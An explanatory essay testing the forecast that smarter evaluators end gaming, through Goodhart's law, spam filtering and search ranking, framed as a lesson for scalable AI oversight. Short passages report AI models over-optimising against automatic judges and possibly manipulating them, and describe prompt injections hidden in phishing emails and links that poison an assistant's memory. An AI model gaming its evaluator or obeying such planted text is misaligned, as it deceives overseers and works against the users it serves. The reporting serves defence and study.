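# Did more capable evaluators ever end manipulation? The track record of that prediction

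## What is the prediction, and what would count as its coming true?

People who build filters, rankings and detectors have often predicted that a capable enough evaluator would make gaming pointless. They have made this prediction about email filters, search engines, credit scores, plagiarism detectors and the systems banks use to spot stolen cards. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers also use evaluators to train and check AI systems. Plans for scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided, rely on better evaluators to keep those systems honest.

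An evaluator, or judge, is any person, rule or model whose verdict decides who gets a reward, such as a place in an inbox, a loan or a pass mark. An evaluator can rarely observe the quality that matters, such as whether a borrower will repay, so it relies on signals, which are features like a word, a link or a payment history. Manipulation, or gaming, means changing what the evaluator sees to get a better verdict without improving the quality that matters. A student who hands in somebody else's essay has gamed the marker, but one who gets a better mark by studying harder has not.

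The reasoning behind the prediction is somewhat persuasive. Gaming an evaluation is worthwhile only when faking a signal is easier than acquiring the underlying quality. A more capable judge can combine more signals, weigh them better and learn from past tricks, and each improvement makes faking harder. If judges improved enough, being honest would become the easiest way to appear honest.

### Three versions of the claim

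"Pointless" can describe three different outcomes, and people who make the prediction seldom specify which they mean. Under *cessation*, manipulators stop trying because it is no longer worth the effort. Under *containment*, they keep trying, possibly in enormous numbers, but so little manipulation succeeds that the people the evaluator serves are hardly harmed. Under *deterrence*, successful manipulation takes more resources than it used to, so fewer people attempt it, and those who still do are after rewards large enough to justify it.

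In the same field, the prediction can be right about containment and wrong about cessation, because manipulators may keep trying even when everyone else rarely encounters the results. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 spam messages. Its users have nearly clean inboxes, but a sender who pays almost nothing per message still has reason to send, and may send more to make up for the blocked messages.

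Different versions of the prediction are easily confused. In 2004, Bill Gates forecast that spam would be "solved" within two years. CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006* took this as the promise of a spam-free world, while the Microsoft spokesman quoted in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* spoke of spam "down to a very manageable level". Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* later concluded that whether the pledge had been kept depended on how one defines "solving".

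### Goodhart's law

The best-known reason to doubt that manipulation would end comes from monetary economics. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, hoping to control inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart writes in an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that each country chose the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. Britain had changed its own system in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

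Goodhart had first presented that paper in Sydney in July 1975, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies it as the law's first appearance. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the law in the wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

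School exams are an everyday example. When nobody teaches with the exam in mind, marks are a fair guide to what pupils know. Once a school's reputation depends on the marks, teachers have reason to drill likely questions. Radix UK's *Big data* observes that results improve because teachers teach to the test. Pupils' knowledge of the subject need not improve. The earlier link between marks and knowledge was still real. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) says the law in general concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

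The exam case combines several ways a score can go wrong, only some of which involve cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In the regressional kind, choosing the highest scorers also selects for luck, because any imperfect score is part merit and part noise. In the extremal kind, extreme scores may lie outside the range in which anyone checked the score against reality. In the causal kind, the authority's own intervention can break the link between score and goal. In the adversarial kind, another party with different aims can break that link, and this is manipulation. A more accurate judge has less noise and so selects less for luck, but greater accuracy isn't guaranteed to help as much against an opponent who studies the judge.

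Evidence about honest error is therefore a poor guide to manipulation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise an AI model hard against an imperfect automatic judge. They did not expect their results to cover cases where the model manipulates the judge, because models at the time were too weak to try, and they warned that their findings might not hold once models could.

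Even a judge's honest errors can do more damage than its average accuracy suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. If huge errors are common enough relative to huge values of the goal, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest scorers.

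### A judge that allows for gaming

Goodhart later worked with the economist Christopher Hennessy on what happens when the judge knows about Goodhart's law and corrects for it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who builds a scoring formula from unmanipulated past data and then publishes it to people who can inflate their signals at a cost.

In the simplest case, the formula adds *w* points for each unit of one signal. An applicant who inflates the signal by an amount *a* gains *wa* points but loses the equivalent of *ca*²/2 points in doing so, where a larger *c* means a larger loss. The net gain is largest at *a* = *w*/*c*, so every applicant inflates by that amount and every score rises by *w*²/*c*. A naive statistician would take these scores at face value, but a better one works out this response in advance and subtracts *w*²/*c*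 from every score, which makes the predictions exactly as good as if nobody had cheated.

The applicants still cheat. If *w* = 2 and *c* = 4, each applicant inflates the signal by half a unit, at a cost of half a point, to gain one point that the formula then subtracts. An applicant who stopped would save the half point but lose a full point, because the formula would still subtract it. Hennessy and Goodhart call this "wasteful data manipulation despite the manipulation being futile". The manipulation is contained, at least as far as the accuracy of the verdicts goes, but it does not stop, and the applicants bear the waste. The statistician has no reason to count that waste, and so relies on the signals more heavily than someone who also weighed the applicants' costs would.

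Each person inflates by *w*/*c*, so doubling the cost *c* deters half the manipulation, whereas correcting the total deters none. The judge in this model knows the cost of every trick, and that cost is the same for everyone. Real judges have a harder task. Hennessy and Goodhart note that in a related model by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, differences between people prevent the judge from removing the bias. The model also leaves out adaptation, the change in manipulators' methods that follows a change in the evaluator, because no one in it can invent a new trick.

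### Five measures

Telling the three versions apart takes five measures: attempts, success rate, harm, displacement and the cost of defence.

Attempts are all the manipulated items that people submit, caught or not, and whether manipulation has ended depends on their number. The success rate is the share of attempts that get the better verdict. Neither figure means much alone. If a filter improves from catching 90% of manipulated items to catching 99%, the share that gets through drops from 10% to 1%, but manipulators who respond by sending ten times as many items get as many through as before.

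Harm means what the people the evaluator serves lose, which can differ a good deal from what manipulators gain. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a study of the evidence available at the start of 2012, Anderson, Barton and colleagues separate criminals' revenue from victims' direct losses and from indirect losses, such as lost trust in online banking. They found that revenue was significantly lower than direct losses. It also matters whose losses a figure covers. Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the fall in British banks' reported card losses after 2008 came from banks pushing the losses onto merchants and cardholders.

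Displacement is when manipulation moves to another target, channel or method instead of stopping. A drop in attempts against one evaluator is poor evidence for cessation or deterrence if the same people are now trying to manipulate a less guarded one.

Defending against manipulation takes software and staff, and it also inconveniences honest people. Anderson and colleagues count that inconvenience too, such as missing an important message because a filter took it for spam. A field can achieve containment and still spend far more on defence than the manipulators earn. The botnet (a network of hijacked computers) behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, by the researchers' account, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention.

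| Version | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation | Attempts fall close to zero and do not reappear elsewhere | Attempts hold steady, grow or move |
| Containment | Harm stays small, at a bearable cost of defence | Serious harm continues, or honest people suffer it through wrong flags |
| Deterrence | Attempts fall as each success becomes dearer, and displacement does not make up the difference | Attempts hold up despite the higher price, or move to a cheaper target |

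Few of the available figures come from neutral parties. Goodhart wrote in the encyclopedia entry that authorities who set a target often want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they notice somebody manipulating the outcome. Sellers of defences can have the opposite motive. Anderson and colleagues say that one source of error in cybercrime statistics is security vendors playing up threats. A company's report that its own filter works and a vendor's report that a threat is rising both need checking against another source.

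### Catch rate, false-positive rate and base rate

Companies like to quote the catch rate, the share of manipulated items that the evaluator flags. On its own it shows very little, since an evaluator that flagged everything would have a catch rate of 100%. To interpret it, readers also need the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest items that the evaluator wrongly flags, and the base rate, which is the share of all items, before any filtering, that are manipulated.

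If 1,000 of 1,000,000 items are bad, a judge that catches 99% of the bad items and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 990 bad items, miss 10, and flag 9,990 honest ones. Only about 9% of its 10,980 flags are right, and the rest are against honest people. Although the judge errs on only 1% of each group, most of its flags are wrong because there are 999 times as many honest items as bad ones.

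Raising the catch rate to 100% barely changes the share of flags that are correct, which stays at about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to about 50%. The base rate matters just as much. If 600,000 of the million items were bad, more than 99% of the original judge's flags would be correct. If deterrence left only 100 bad items, about 1% would be. Deterring manipulators therefore makes each flag less reliable unless the judge's false-positive rate also falls.

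Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. In the paper's example, a small installation logs 1,000,000 records a day, of which about 20 belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of its alarms were genuine, and Axelsson doubted that real detectors could reach that rate while still catching most attacks. In this analysis, the false-positive rate is the limiting factor. Axelsson also expected that if few alarms were genuine, the person on duty would quickly learn to ignore all of them, however many intrusions the detector caught.

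### Grading the forecasts

Forecasts differ in how far they commit the people who make them. An explicit forecast names an outcome that could fail to happen, ideally with a date. Gates's two-year deadline for spam is one example, although it relied more on charging senders than on smarter filters. Another is the early claim that PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, was virtually immune to commercial manipulation. A hedged forecast comes with conditions or uses a term, such as "manageable", that fits many outcomes. An implied forecast appears only in marketing, for example when a vendor advertises a 99% catch rate and leaves customers to conclude that the problem is over.

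A failed explicit forecast is the strongest evidence against the people who made it, provided that its conditions held. If it depended on a reform that nobody adopted, we learn little about better judges from its failure. A failed implied forecast, such as one in a sales pitch, is weak evidence because the vendor's own engineers may never have believed it. In some fields, nobody may have made a clear forecast at all. We can still use the five measures to determine which of the three outcomes occurred there, but it would be unfair to invent a prediction afterwards and mark it wrong.

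## Did filters that learn end email spam?

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, and most of it is advertising or fraud. The evaluator is the filter that decides whether each message reaches the inbox. The first filters followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, such as blocking messages with subject lines in capitals, and spammers soon learned to word their messages to avoid them. Programmers then built filters that learned from examples, and some hoped these would end spam.

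### Graham's forecast and later doubt

In August 2002, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham predicted that filters would end spam. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) argued that spammers could get around any other barrier but always had to deliver their message, so if programmers could write software that recognised those messages, "there is no way they can get around that". Spammers send spam because it pays, and Graham expected that if filters cut the number of replies far enough, "the spammers will actually stop sending it".

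This prediction that spam would end holds only if the software keeps recognising spam after spammers respond. Graham recognised this, and compared most earlier defences to pesticides that breed resistant insects. Graham wrote that anyone proposing a filter should be able to say how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how it worked. Graham's answer for a learning filter was that spammers would have to make their messages indistinguishable from each recipient's ordinary mail, which is hard to do with a sales pitch.

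By December Graham had noticed a different weakness. As few as 15 people in a million replied to spam, Graham (2002) wrote in a second essay, and spammers bothered the whole million to reach them. Filters that protected everyone except those 15 would not hurt the spammers, so whether filtering would kill spam "depends entirely on what those 15 idiots do". Learning filters needed users to sort their own junk mail, and Graham suspected that the people who replied to spam were also the least likely to bother. Graham urged AOL and Microsoft to ship pre-trained filters, and ended with a more modest forecast that with filters people would at least see less spam.

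### How a naive Bayes filter works

Graham's filter compares how often each word appears in a collection of spam and a collection of legitimate mail. In one of Graham's examples, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Those rates are 0.2 and 0.006, so the word's spam probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.006), or about 0.97. Graham's working version counted every legitimate use twice to make the filter less likely to mark legitimate mail as spam, which would lower the figure for "cash" to about 0.94.

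When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5. It then combines them:

*p* = ∏*pᵢ* / (∏*pᵢ* + ∏(1 − *pᵢ*))

Here *pᵢ* is the spam probability of word *i*, and ∏ means multiplying the values for all the chosen words. If *p* is above 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. Programmers call this a naive Bayes filter because it applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, on the naive assumption that words occur independently. Graham's version also assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, because the proportion in Graham's inbox changed from hour to hour.

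Suppose a message contains three telling words, with spam probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.2. The product of these probabilities is 0.1881 and the product of their complements is 0.0004. The message's combined spam probability, *p*, is therefore about 0.998, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds three innocent words that each score 0.01, *p* falls to about 0.0005 and the message gets through, although the sales pitch hasn't changed.

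One advertisement got past Graham's filter because it happened to contain the names of programming languages he used and the surname of a friend. He was not very worried, because most people's mail doesn't contain those words. The words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate come from their own work and friendships, and Graham thought spammers had no way to find out what those words were.

The early results were very good. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reported that Graham's filter missed only four of the roughly 1,750 spam messages he received between December 10, 2002 and January 10, 2003. It caught about 99.75% of spam, compared with 92% for a filter that Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin had described in 1998. Graham's filter wrongly flagged five of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, though he thought the sample too small to trust. One of the five came from someone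 in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals. The filter had recently begun to treat capital letters as a signal, which helped it catch spam but also made it flag this message.

These figures are from early in the contest between spammers and statistical filters. Graham acknowledged that spammers had not yet seriously tried to fool such filters, and asked what would happen when they did.

### A sceptic and Bill Gates

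*Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a blog post written in reply to Graham, accepted that learning filters would soon block more than 90% of the spam of the time. But it predicted that less than a year after their wide deployment "they will no longer work", because spammers would build filters of their own and rewrite each message until it passed. The post also argued that a message able to get past the best text filter would get past every other kind. No automated filter would then work, and the only remedies left would be networks of trusted senders or a charge for sending email.

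The prediction about automated filtering was wrong. Filters still stop nearly all spam in tests, and people can still send email for free. The post treated filtering as a matter of reading text, but filters can also use the sender's record, the network a message came from and the page behind a link. The one-year deadline is harder to judge because today's products combine many methods, so their results can't show how well a simple word filter was working by 2004. The post was right about where spam was heading, however. It described future spam as a bland business note with a link, and Graham predicted nearly the same thing.

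Gates's forecast that spam would be "solved" by 2006 hardly tests whether smarter filters can end spam. CBS News reported that he planned to make senders prove themselves. They might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could handle, or their computers might have to do a calculation that was easy for a few messages but impractical for millions. Gates expected a third method to dominate in the long run, in which a stranger would have to pay if the recipient did not want the message. All three make sending harder or more expensive without making filters better at telling spam from legitimate mail. Spam continued after 2006, but email never adopted a general system of payments from strangers, so the forecast's central condition did not hold.

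Checks on the sender's identity became routine, and spammers learned to pass them. Microsoft's quarterly *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sender who reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours on June 1, 2026. The messages impersonated executives and asked for customers' payment records or for a salary to be sent to a different account. They passed the standard identity checks because those checks establish which domain sent a message, and the sender had set up a domain and authenticated it properly.

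### How spammers adapted

Spammers first responded by disguising incriminating words, either misspelling them or breaking them up with spaces and punctuation. This worked against filters that looked for fixed words, but Graham found that it helped a learning filter. Honest people seldom write "Freee", so once the filter had processed a few spams containing it, the misspelling became better evidence of spam than "Free".

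Padding a message with innocent words was a more serious threat, as the arithmetic above suggests. Random words do little, because the filter counts only the fifteen words furthest from neutral. Spammers need words that are much more common in legitimate mail than in spam. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that adding such words could get much previously blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. Attackers who could test messages on the filter needed to add fewer words.

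Graham had foreseen the danger of letting spammers test their messages. By January 2003 a company was offering to run customers' mail through SpamAssassin, a popular rule-based filter, and tell them whether it would pass. Graham was therefore pessimistic about network-wide filters but hopeful about personal ones, because a spammer can't test messages against a million different filters. But a personal filter needs its owner to train it, and Graham doubted that the people who replied to spam would do that.

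Spammers also put their text into images, where a program that reads only text cannot detect it. In 2002 this did not help them much, because filters could still recognize the spam by its image code and link. A newer version uses QR codes, which hide a link from text scanners and move the victim to a phone that an employer may not protect. Microsoft detected 7.6 million QR code attacks in January 2026 and 18.7 million in March. By June the monthly figure had fallen to 8.3 million, and the remaining attackers were shifting from PDF files to Word documents. PDFs carried 79% of the codes in April and 58% in June, while the share in Word documents rose to 40%.

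### Invisible characters and hidden instructions

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers were looking for emails that hid instructions to AI systems in invisible characters, which a computer processes but a screen does not show. They found a campaign of fake business-loan offers that split words such as "funding" in a new way, by inserting one of these characters. Recipients saw a normal word, but a filter that searched for "funding" would find two fragments with an unfamiliar character between them.

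The researchers' detection rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million on February 26, and heavy use of the trick lasted until mid-May, with a pause nearly every weekend. The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own filter. Over 99% of the messages triggered other defences, including checks on the sender's reputation and on links. Even if all the others had got through, that would have been fewer than 24,000 messages on the busiest day. The filter can also take a picture of a message and read the words as the recipient would see them.

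These invisible characters almost never occur in honest mail, so their presence became evidence of spam, as the misspellings of 2002 had. They do occur in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, and the researchers had to add an exception after Microsoft's first rule flagged innocent messages containing those flags. The spam campaign began before the spammers adopted the trick and continued after they dropped it.

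Other emails do carry the hidden instructions that Microsoft was originally looking for. Some people let an AI assistant read and summarise their mail, and attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means writing text that the assistant may mistake for a command from its user. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found emails meant to manipulate both the human reader and the assistant. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes numerous real attempts at a related trick, using links meant to plant a lasting recommendation, for instance for a particular company, in an assistant's memory when somebody clicks them.

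Microsoft (2026) announced in July that its email security service would detect such messages and quarantine the clearest cases. Microsoft says the service caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks, according to Touil (2026) on the email trade site SMTPedia. That is tiny beside the billions of fraudulent emails that the company detects each month. The count includes only attempts that Microsoft caught, so it doesn't show whether the attack is rare or the service usually misses it.

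### What gets through in 2026

Virus Bulletin, an organisation that tests security software, regularly runs filters on streams of wanted and unwanted mail. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports the September 2026 test results for ten commercial-style "full" products and one open-source filter. Nine of the ten full products earned an award. One of them, Bitdefender's, caught 99.994% of spam and 99.970% of phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or other valuable information), and flagged no legitimate mail.

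Those figures are better than Graham's, even though spammers have had more than twenty years to practise. They probably overstate the industry's performance somewhat, because vendors could choose private testing, and about half of the products did not appear in the public results. Bitdefender's filter also missed 30 of every 100,000 phishing messages, compared with 6 of every 100,000 spam messages in general.

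Răileanu and Luca describe three messages that filters found difficult. A Dutch message warned of "631 dangerous viruses" and offered a discount on antivirus software, a German one mentioned an unpaid invoice, and a third told customers of a Romanian bank to renew a consent form. None had an attachment, and the German and Romanian messages came from domains that passed an identity check. Each message contained a link that led to the danger through one or more redirections.

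This is close to the spam that Graham and the sceptic had both imagined. Graham had suggested sending a program to visit the linked page and judge its contents. The sceptic replied that this would only move the arms race back a step, and that is what happened. The page behind the German invoice collected details of the visitor's browser and time zone before sending anyone onwards, so a simple scanning program might find nothing suspicious. Other attackers stopped filters by putting a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from machines, in front of the fraudulent page. Gates had wanted to use puzzles like these against spammers.

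Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or documents, can work without even a link. Microsoft found that between April and June 2026, 87–92% of the opening messages were generic remarks such as "Are you at your desk?" The request comes once the victim has replied. Graham thought filters would force spammers to write text so bland that hardly anybody would respond. But a bland message can still get an answer if it seems to come from the victim's boss, and the fraudster needs very few answers if each could lead to a large transfer.

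### Following the money

The December essay gives figures for checking Graham's argument that filters would bankrupt spammers. One spammer charged $22,000 to send an advertisement to 250 million addresses. At 15 replies per million, the client would get 3,750 replies at about $5.90 each. If a filter stopped 99% of the messages at random, only about 38 replies would remain, at nearly $590 each, which few advertisers would pay.

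The result changes if the filter protects people unevenly. Suppose it still stops 99% of messages, but the unprotected 1% of recipients includes everyone who would reply. The client still gets 3,750 replies at $5.90 each. Two filters with the same catch rate can therefore affect a spammer's income very differently, which is why Graham worried so much about a handful of careless users.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a working botnet and tracked what happened to the spam it sent. Purchases were far rarer than the 15 replies per million that Graham had called abominably low. Sending spam through hijacked computers is so cheap that it stays profitable unless filters are nearly perfect.

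Kirill Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for a part of the business that spammers could not cheaply replace. They followed advertised goods from the link in the email to the sale, and made purchases to see who handled the money. A few banks processed the payments for nearly all of the goods. *Priceless*, by Damon McCoy and colleagues (2012), found that when brand owners complained and card networks pressured those banks, sellers lost their accounts and had trouble finding new ones.

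This deterred spammers effectively, and better filters played no part in it. But it works only when spam leads to a card payment. Of the emails with malicious attachments or similar payloads that Microsoft detected in the second quarter of 2026, 94–96% were designed to steal passwords, and a password thief doesn't need a merchant account. Payment pressure therefore has little effect on this kind of spam, though nobody has shown that the sellers of pills and fake watches switched to it.

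### The five measures

Spam has been contained for most recipients, but senders clearly haven't stopped trying. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second. The third-quarter edition of its *Email threat landscape* reports 7.3 billion, including nearly 3 billion in September, 41% more than in August. These totals cover only the phishing that one company detected and leave out ordinary advertising spam, so they don't show what share of all email is spam or how that share has changed since 2002.

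Each phishing email has a very low chance of getting past a filter. If all 7.3 billion of the third quarter's phishing emails had gone through a filter that missed 0.03%, as Bitdefender's did in the September test, about 2.2 million would still have reached an inbox. Filters may also miss more in everyday use than in a test. Microsoft (2026) called the removal of messages after delivery "an increasingly critical backstop" in a comparison that ranked its own product first for catching serious threats before delivery.

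*Harm* is the least certain of the five. Most people see little spam, as Graham predicted in his more modest forecast. But the messages that are hardest to filter are attempts at fraud, and one of those can do more damage than a thousand advertisements, so the number of delivered messages is a poor measure of victims' losses. Some harm also comes from messages that the filter correctly identified as malicious. In the third quarter, Microsoft detected about 129 million malicious messages that faked the addresses of well-known business services. Many of these reached their targets because users or their employers had set up exceptions that overrode the filter.

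*Displacement* is easiest to see after a police operation. In March 2026 Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out ready-made phishing tools. Emails linked to it fell from 8.9 million in February to about 21,000 in July, and by the end of June no single rival had replaced it at a similar scale. But Tycoon2FA had accounted for well under 1% of the phishing emails that Microsoft detected, and Microsoft detected more phishing emails overall in September than before the operation.

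Attackers are also moving beyond email. Microsoft reported that by the end of June, malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, were running at nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. The callers often pretend to be technical support staff. An email filter cannot stop these calls, however accurate it becomes. There are only thousands of them a week, though, and email attacks have continued, so for now attackers are adding calls more than replacing email with them.

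People who have never sent spam bear most of the cost of defence. The gap that Anderson and colleagues found between spending on prevention and spammers' earnings dates from when pill advertising was at its peak, but it has an obvious cause. A spammer needs only one method that works, while a mail provider has to check senders, links, attachments and images in every message. Filters also harm honest senders when they block their mail. Organisations create exceptions to avoid this, and attackers can exploit those exceptions, as the 129 million faked messages show.

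## Did better ranking end the manipulation of search results?

The evaluator is the search engine's ranking system, which determines which of perhaps millions of pages matching a query are listed first. The reward is visitors, who bring sales or advertising income. Unlike a spam filter, which can deliver every honest email, a search engine can put only one page at the top, so even the owner of a good page has a reason to game the ranking, if only because competitors do.

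Early engines ranked pages mainly by matching words, so site owners repeated popular search terms or hid them where visitors wouldn't notice. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) described companies that already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Results were poor in any case. In November 1997, they wrote, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name. They hoped their prototype, Google, would do better by analysing the links between pages.

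### The claim of immunity

Google's method, PageRank, scores a page by the links it receives. Page, Brin and colleagues described it in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), where they warned that any method that counts replicable features of pages is prone to manipulation, because anyone with a simple program can create a huge number of pages. A plain count of links would fail for this reason.

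Page and colleagues' well-known claim of being "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests" applied only to "personalised" PageRanks, which start from pages that a particular user trusts. They reasoned that a page can score well only if an important page, or very many unimportant ones, link to it. A company could still buy links on important sites, but they thought the cost kept this under control. Brin and Page similarly wrote in their paper on the prototype that personalisation could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

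The word "immune" suggests that manipulation would stop. The argument about cost supports only deterrence.

### How PageRank works

The calculation gives every page a small base score. Each page then passes most of its score on to the pages it links to, in equal shares. For a page *A*, the formula is

PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(*T*₁)/C(*T*₁) + … + PR(*Tₙ*)/C(*Tₙ*)]

Here *T*₁ to *Tₙ* are the pages that link to *A*, C(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, and *d* is a damping factor, usually 0.85, so the base score is 0.15. A page with a score of 4 and two links adds 0.85 × 4/2 = 1.7 to each page it links to, while a page with the same score and 100 links adds 0.034. Because each score depends on others, a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. The average score is 1 if every page has at least one link.

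Brin and Page explain PageRank by imagining a person who clicks on links at random, sometimes gets bored, and starts again on a random page. A page's score reflects how often this person would land on it.

The ordinary version of PageRank is easy to cheat. Someone could create 1,000 pages that link only to one target, at almost no cost. If no pages link to these new pages, each has only the base score of 0.15 and passes 0.1275 to the target. Together they raise the target's score to 0.15 + 127.5, or about 127.7, while an average page scores 1.

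The personalised version gives the entire base score to one trusted page, or to a small group of them, so the bored surfer always returns to a trusted page. The invented pages now have a score of zero and pass on zero, however many there are. Page and colleagues were right about this. But a link from any page that the trusted one leads to is still valuable. If such a page has a score of 1,000 and 50 links, each link is worth 0.85 × 1,000/50 = 17 points, whether the site's owner added it out of admiration for the target or was paid for it.

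The price of a link will deter a hobbyist, but not a casino or lender that can earn more from the visitors than the link costs. Google also keeps the details of its ranking secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely it has ever followed the trusted-page version, and the forecast's main condition may never have been fully met.

### From link farms to borrowed reputations

Manipulators exploited the scoring arithmetic by building link farms, large networks of low-quality sites that link to one another. They also sought links from sites that already had a good score. Google's current spam policies list many ways of trading for links, including giving money, free products or a link in return. Google accepts that people buy links as advertising, as long as the seller uses a label to tell search engines to give no ranking credit. Sellers have little reason to add the label when their customers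 want ranking credit.

Other site owners tailored the text of their pages to the ranking instead. Content farms produced cheap articles in bulk to match popular queries. In February 2011 Google released an update, later known as Panda, to lower the rank of sites that copied from others or offered little of use, and said it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Penguin followed in April 2012 and targeted sites that stuffed pages with keywords or took part in link schemes. Google said it affected about 3.1% of English queries. These percentages measure how widely results changed and don't show how much manipulation remained.

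SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that Google introduced in 2018, comes closest to the evaluator in the prediction, since it can learn new patterns from examples. Google reported that SpamBrain found nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021. SpamBrain may have caught a larger share of spam sites, people may have made far more of them, or both. The figures don't show which, because they don't include the spam sites SpamBrain missed.

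More recently, manipulators have exploited the reputations of established sites. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. This lets a newspaper's articles rank well before anyone has linked to them, but it also helps outsiders who pay to put unrelated pages on the newspaper's site. Google's examples include a medical site with a page about the "best casinos" and an educational site with sponsored reviews of payday loans. Other manipulators buy the expired domain of a trusted site, such as an elementary school's, and fill it with gambling content.

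In March 2024 Google (2024) introduced policies against three practices that it had seen "grow in popularity": abusing expired web addresses, abusing a site's reputation, and producing pages in bulk to manipulate rankings. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes a change to the ranking system that month, intended to show less content "that feels like it was made to attract clicks". Google later said that its results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, more than the 40% reduction it had expected, but outsiders cannot check the 45% figure.

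Renting space on a trusted site is close to the loophole that Page and colleagues dismissed in 1998. The manipulator pays to benefit from a reputation that someone else earned honestly.

### A year of product searches

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) measured, from outside the search companies, how much low-quality content still reached the top of the results. They ran 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo and saved the top 20 results for each, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses a simple word-matching formula to search a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

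They paid particular attention to affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader follows one and buys something. These links give a site a reason to attract visitors without putting much work into its reviews.

| Where the pages came from | Share with affiliate links | Share that were reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
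| The web sample as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |

The commercial engines returned far more affiliate pages than ChatNoir, the simple engine, but this does not by itself show that manipulation succeeded. They also returned more reviews, which are what people who search for "best headphones" want. If ChatNoir had returned as many reviews as Google, and its affiliate pages had increased in proportion, about 25% of its results would have had affiliate links, not far below Google's 29%. The same rough correction for Bing gives 27%, compared with Bing's actual 42%, so Bing's higher share is harder to explain by the number of reviews.

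Respected reviewers also use affiliate links, so a link alone doesn't show that a page is manipulative. Bevendorff and colleagues therefore also classified the most common sites by hand. Of 45 sites in Google's results, they labelled four as spam and seven as "review farms" that turn out low-effort product lists. Only one was a dedicated review site with authentic tests, though 14 were magazines or newspapers that also review products. Of 62 sites in DuckDuckGo's results, they labelled 19 as spam. The two researchers who labelled the sites sometimes disagreed about whether one was a magazine or a review farm, or whether a review farm should count as spam. A ranking system has no clear standard to learn from if careful human readers can't agree on where honest content ends.

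After Google changed its ranking, spam sites often vanished from the repeated searches immediately or within two weeks, and the number of affiliate links per page dropped. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their positions. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites, which the researchers took as a hint that adding a low-quality review section to an established site was profitable.

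Bevendorff and colleagues considered whether search engines were losing to manipulation, beating it, or alternately gaining and losing ground. They judged the third most likely. Google's results improved somewhat over the year, and Bing sharply reduced the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages. But the pages' vocabulary became more repetitive on all the engines, which the researchers took as a sign that quality had not improved.

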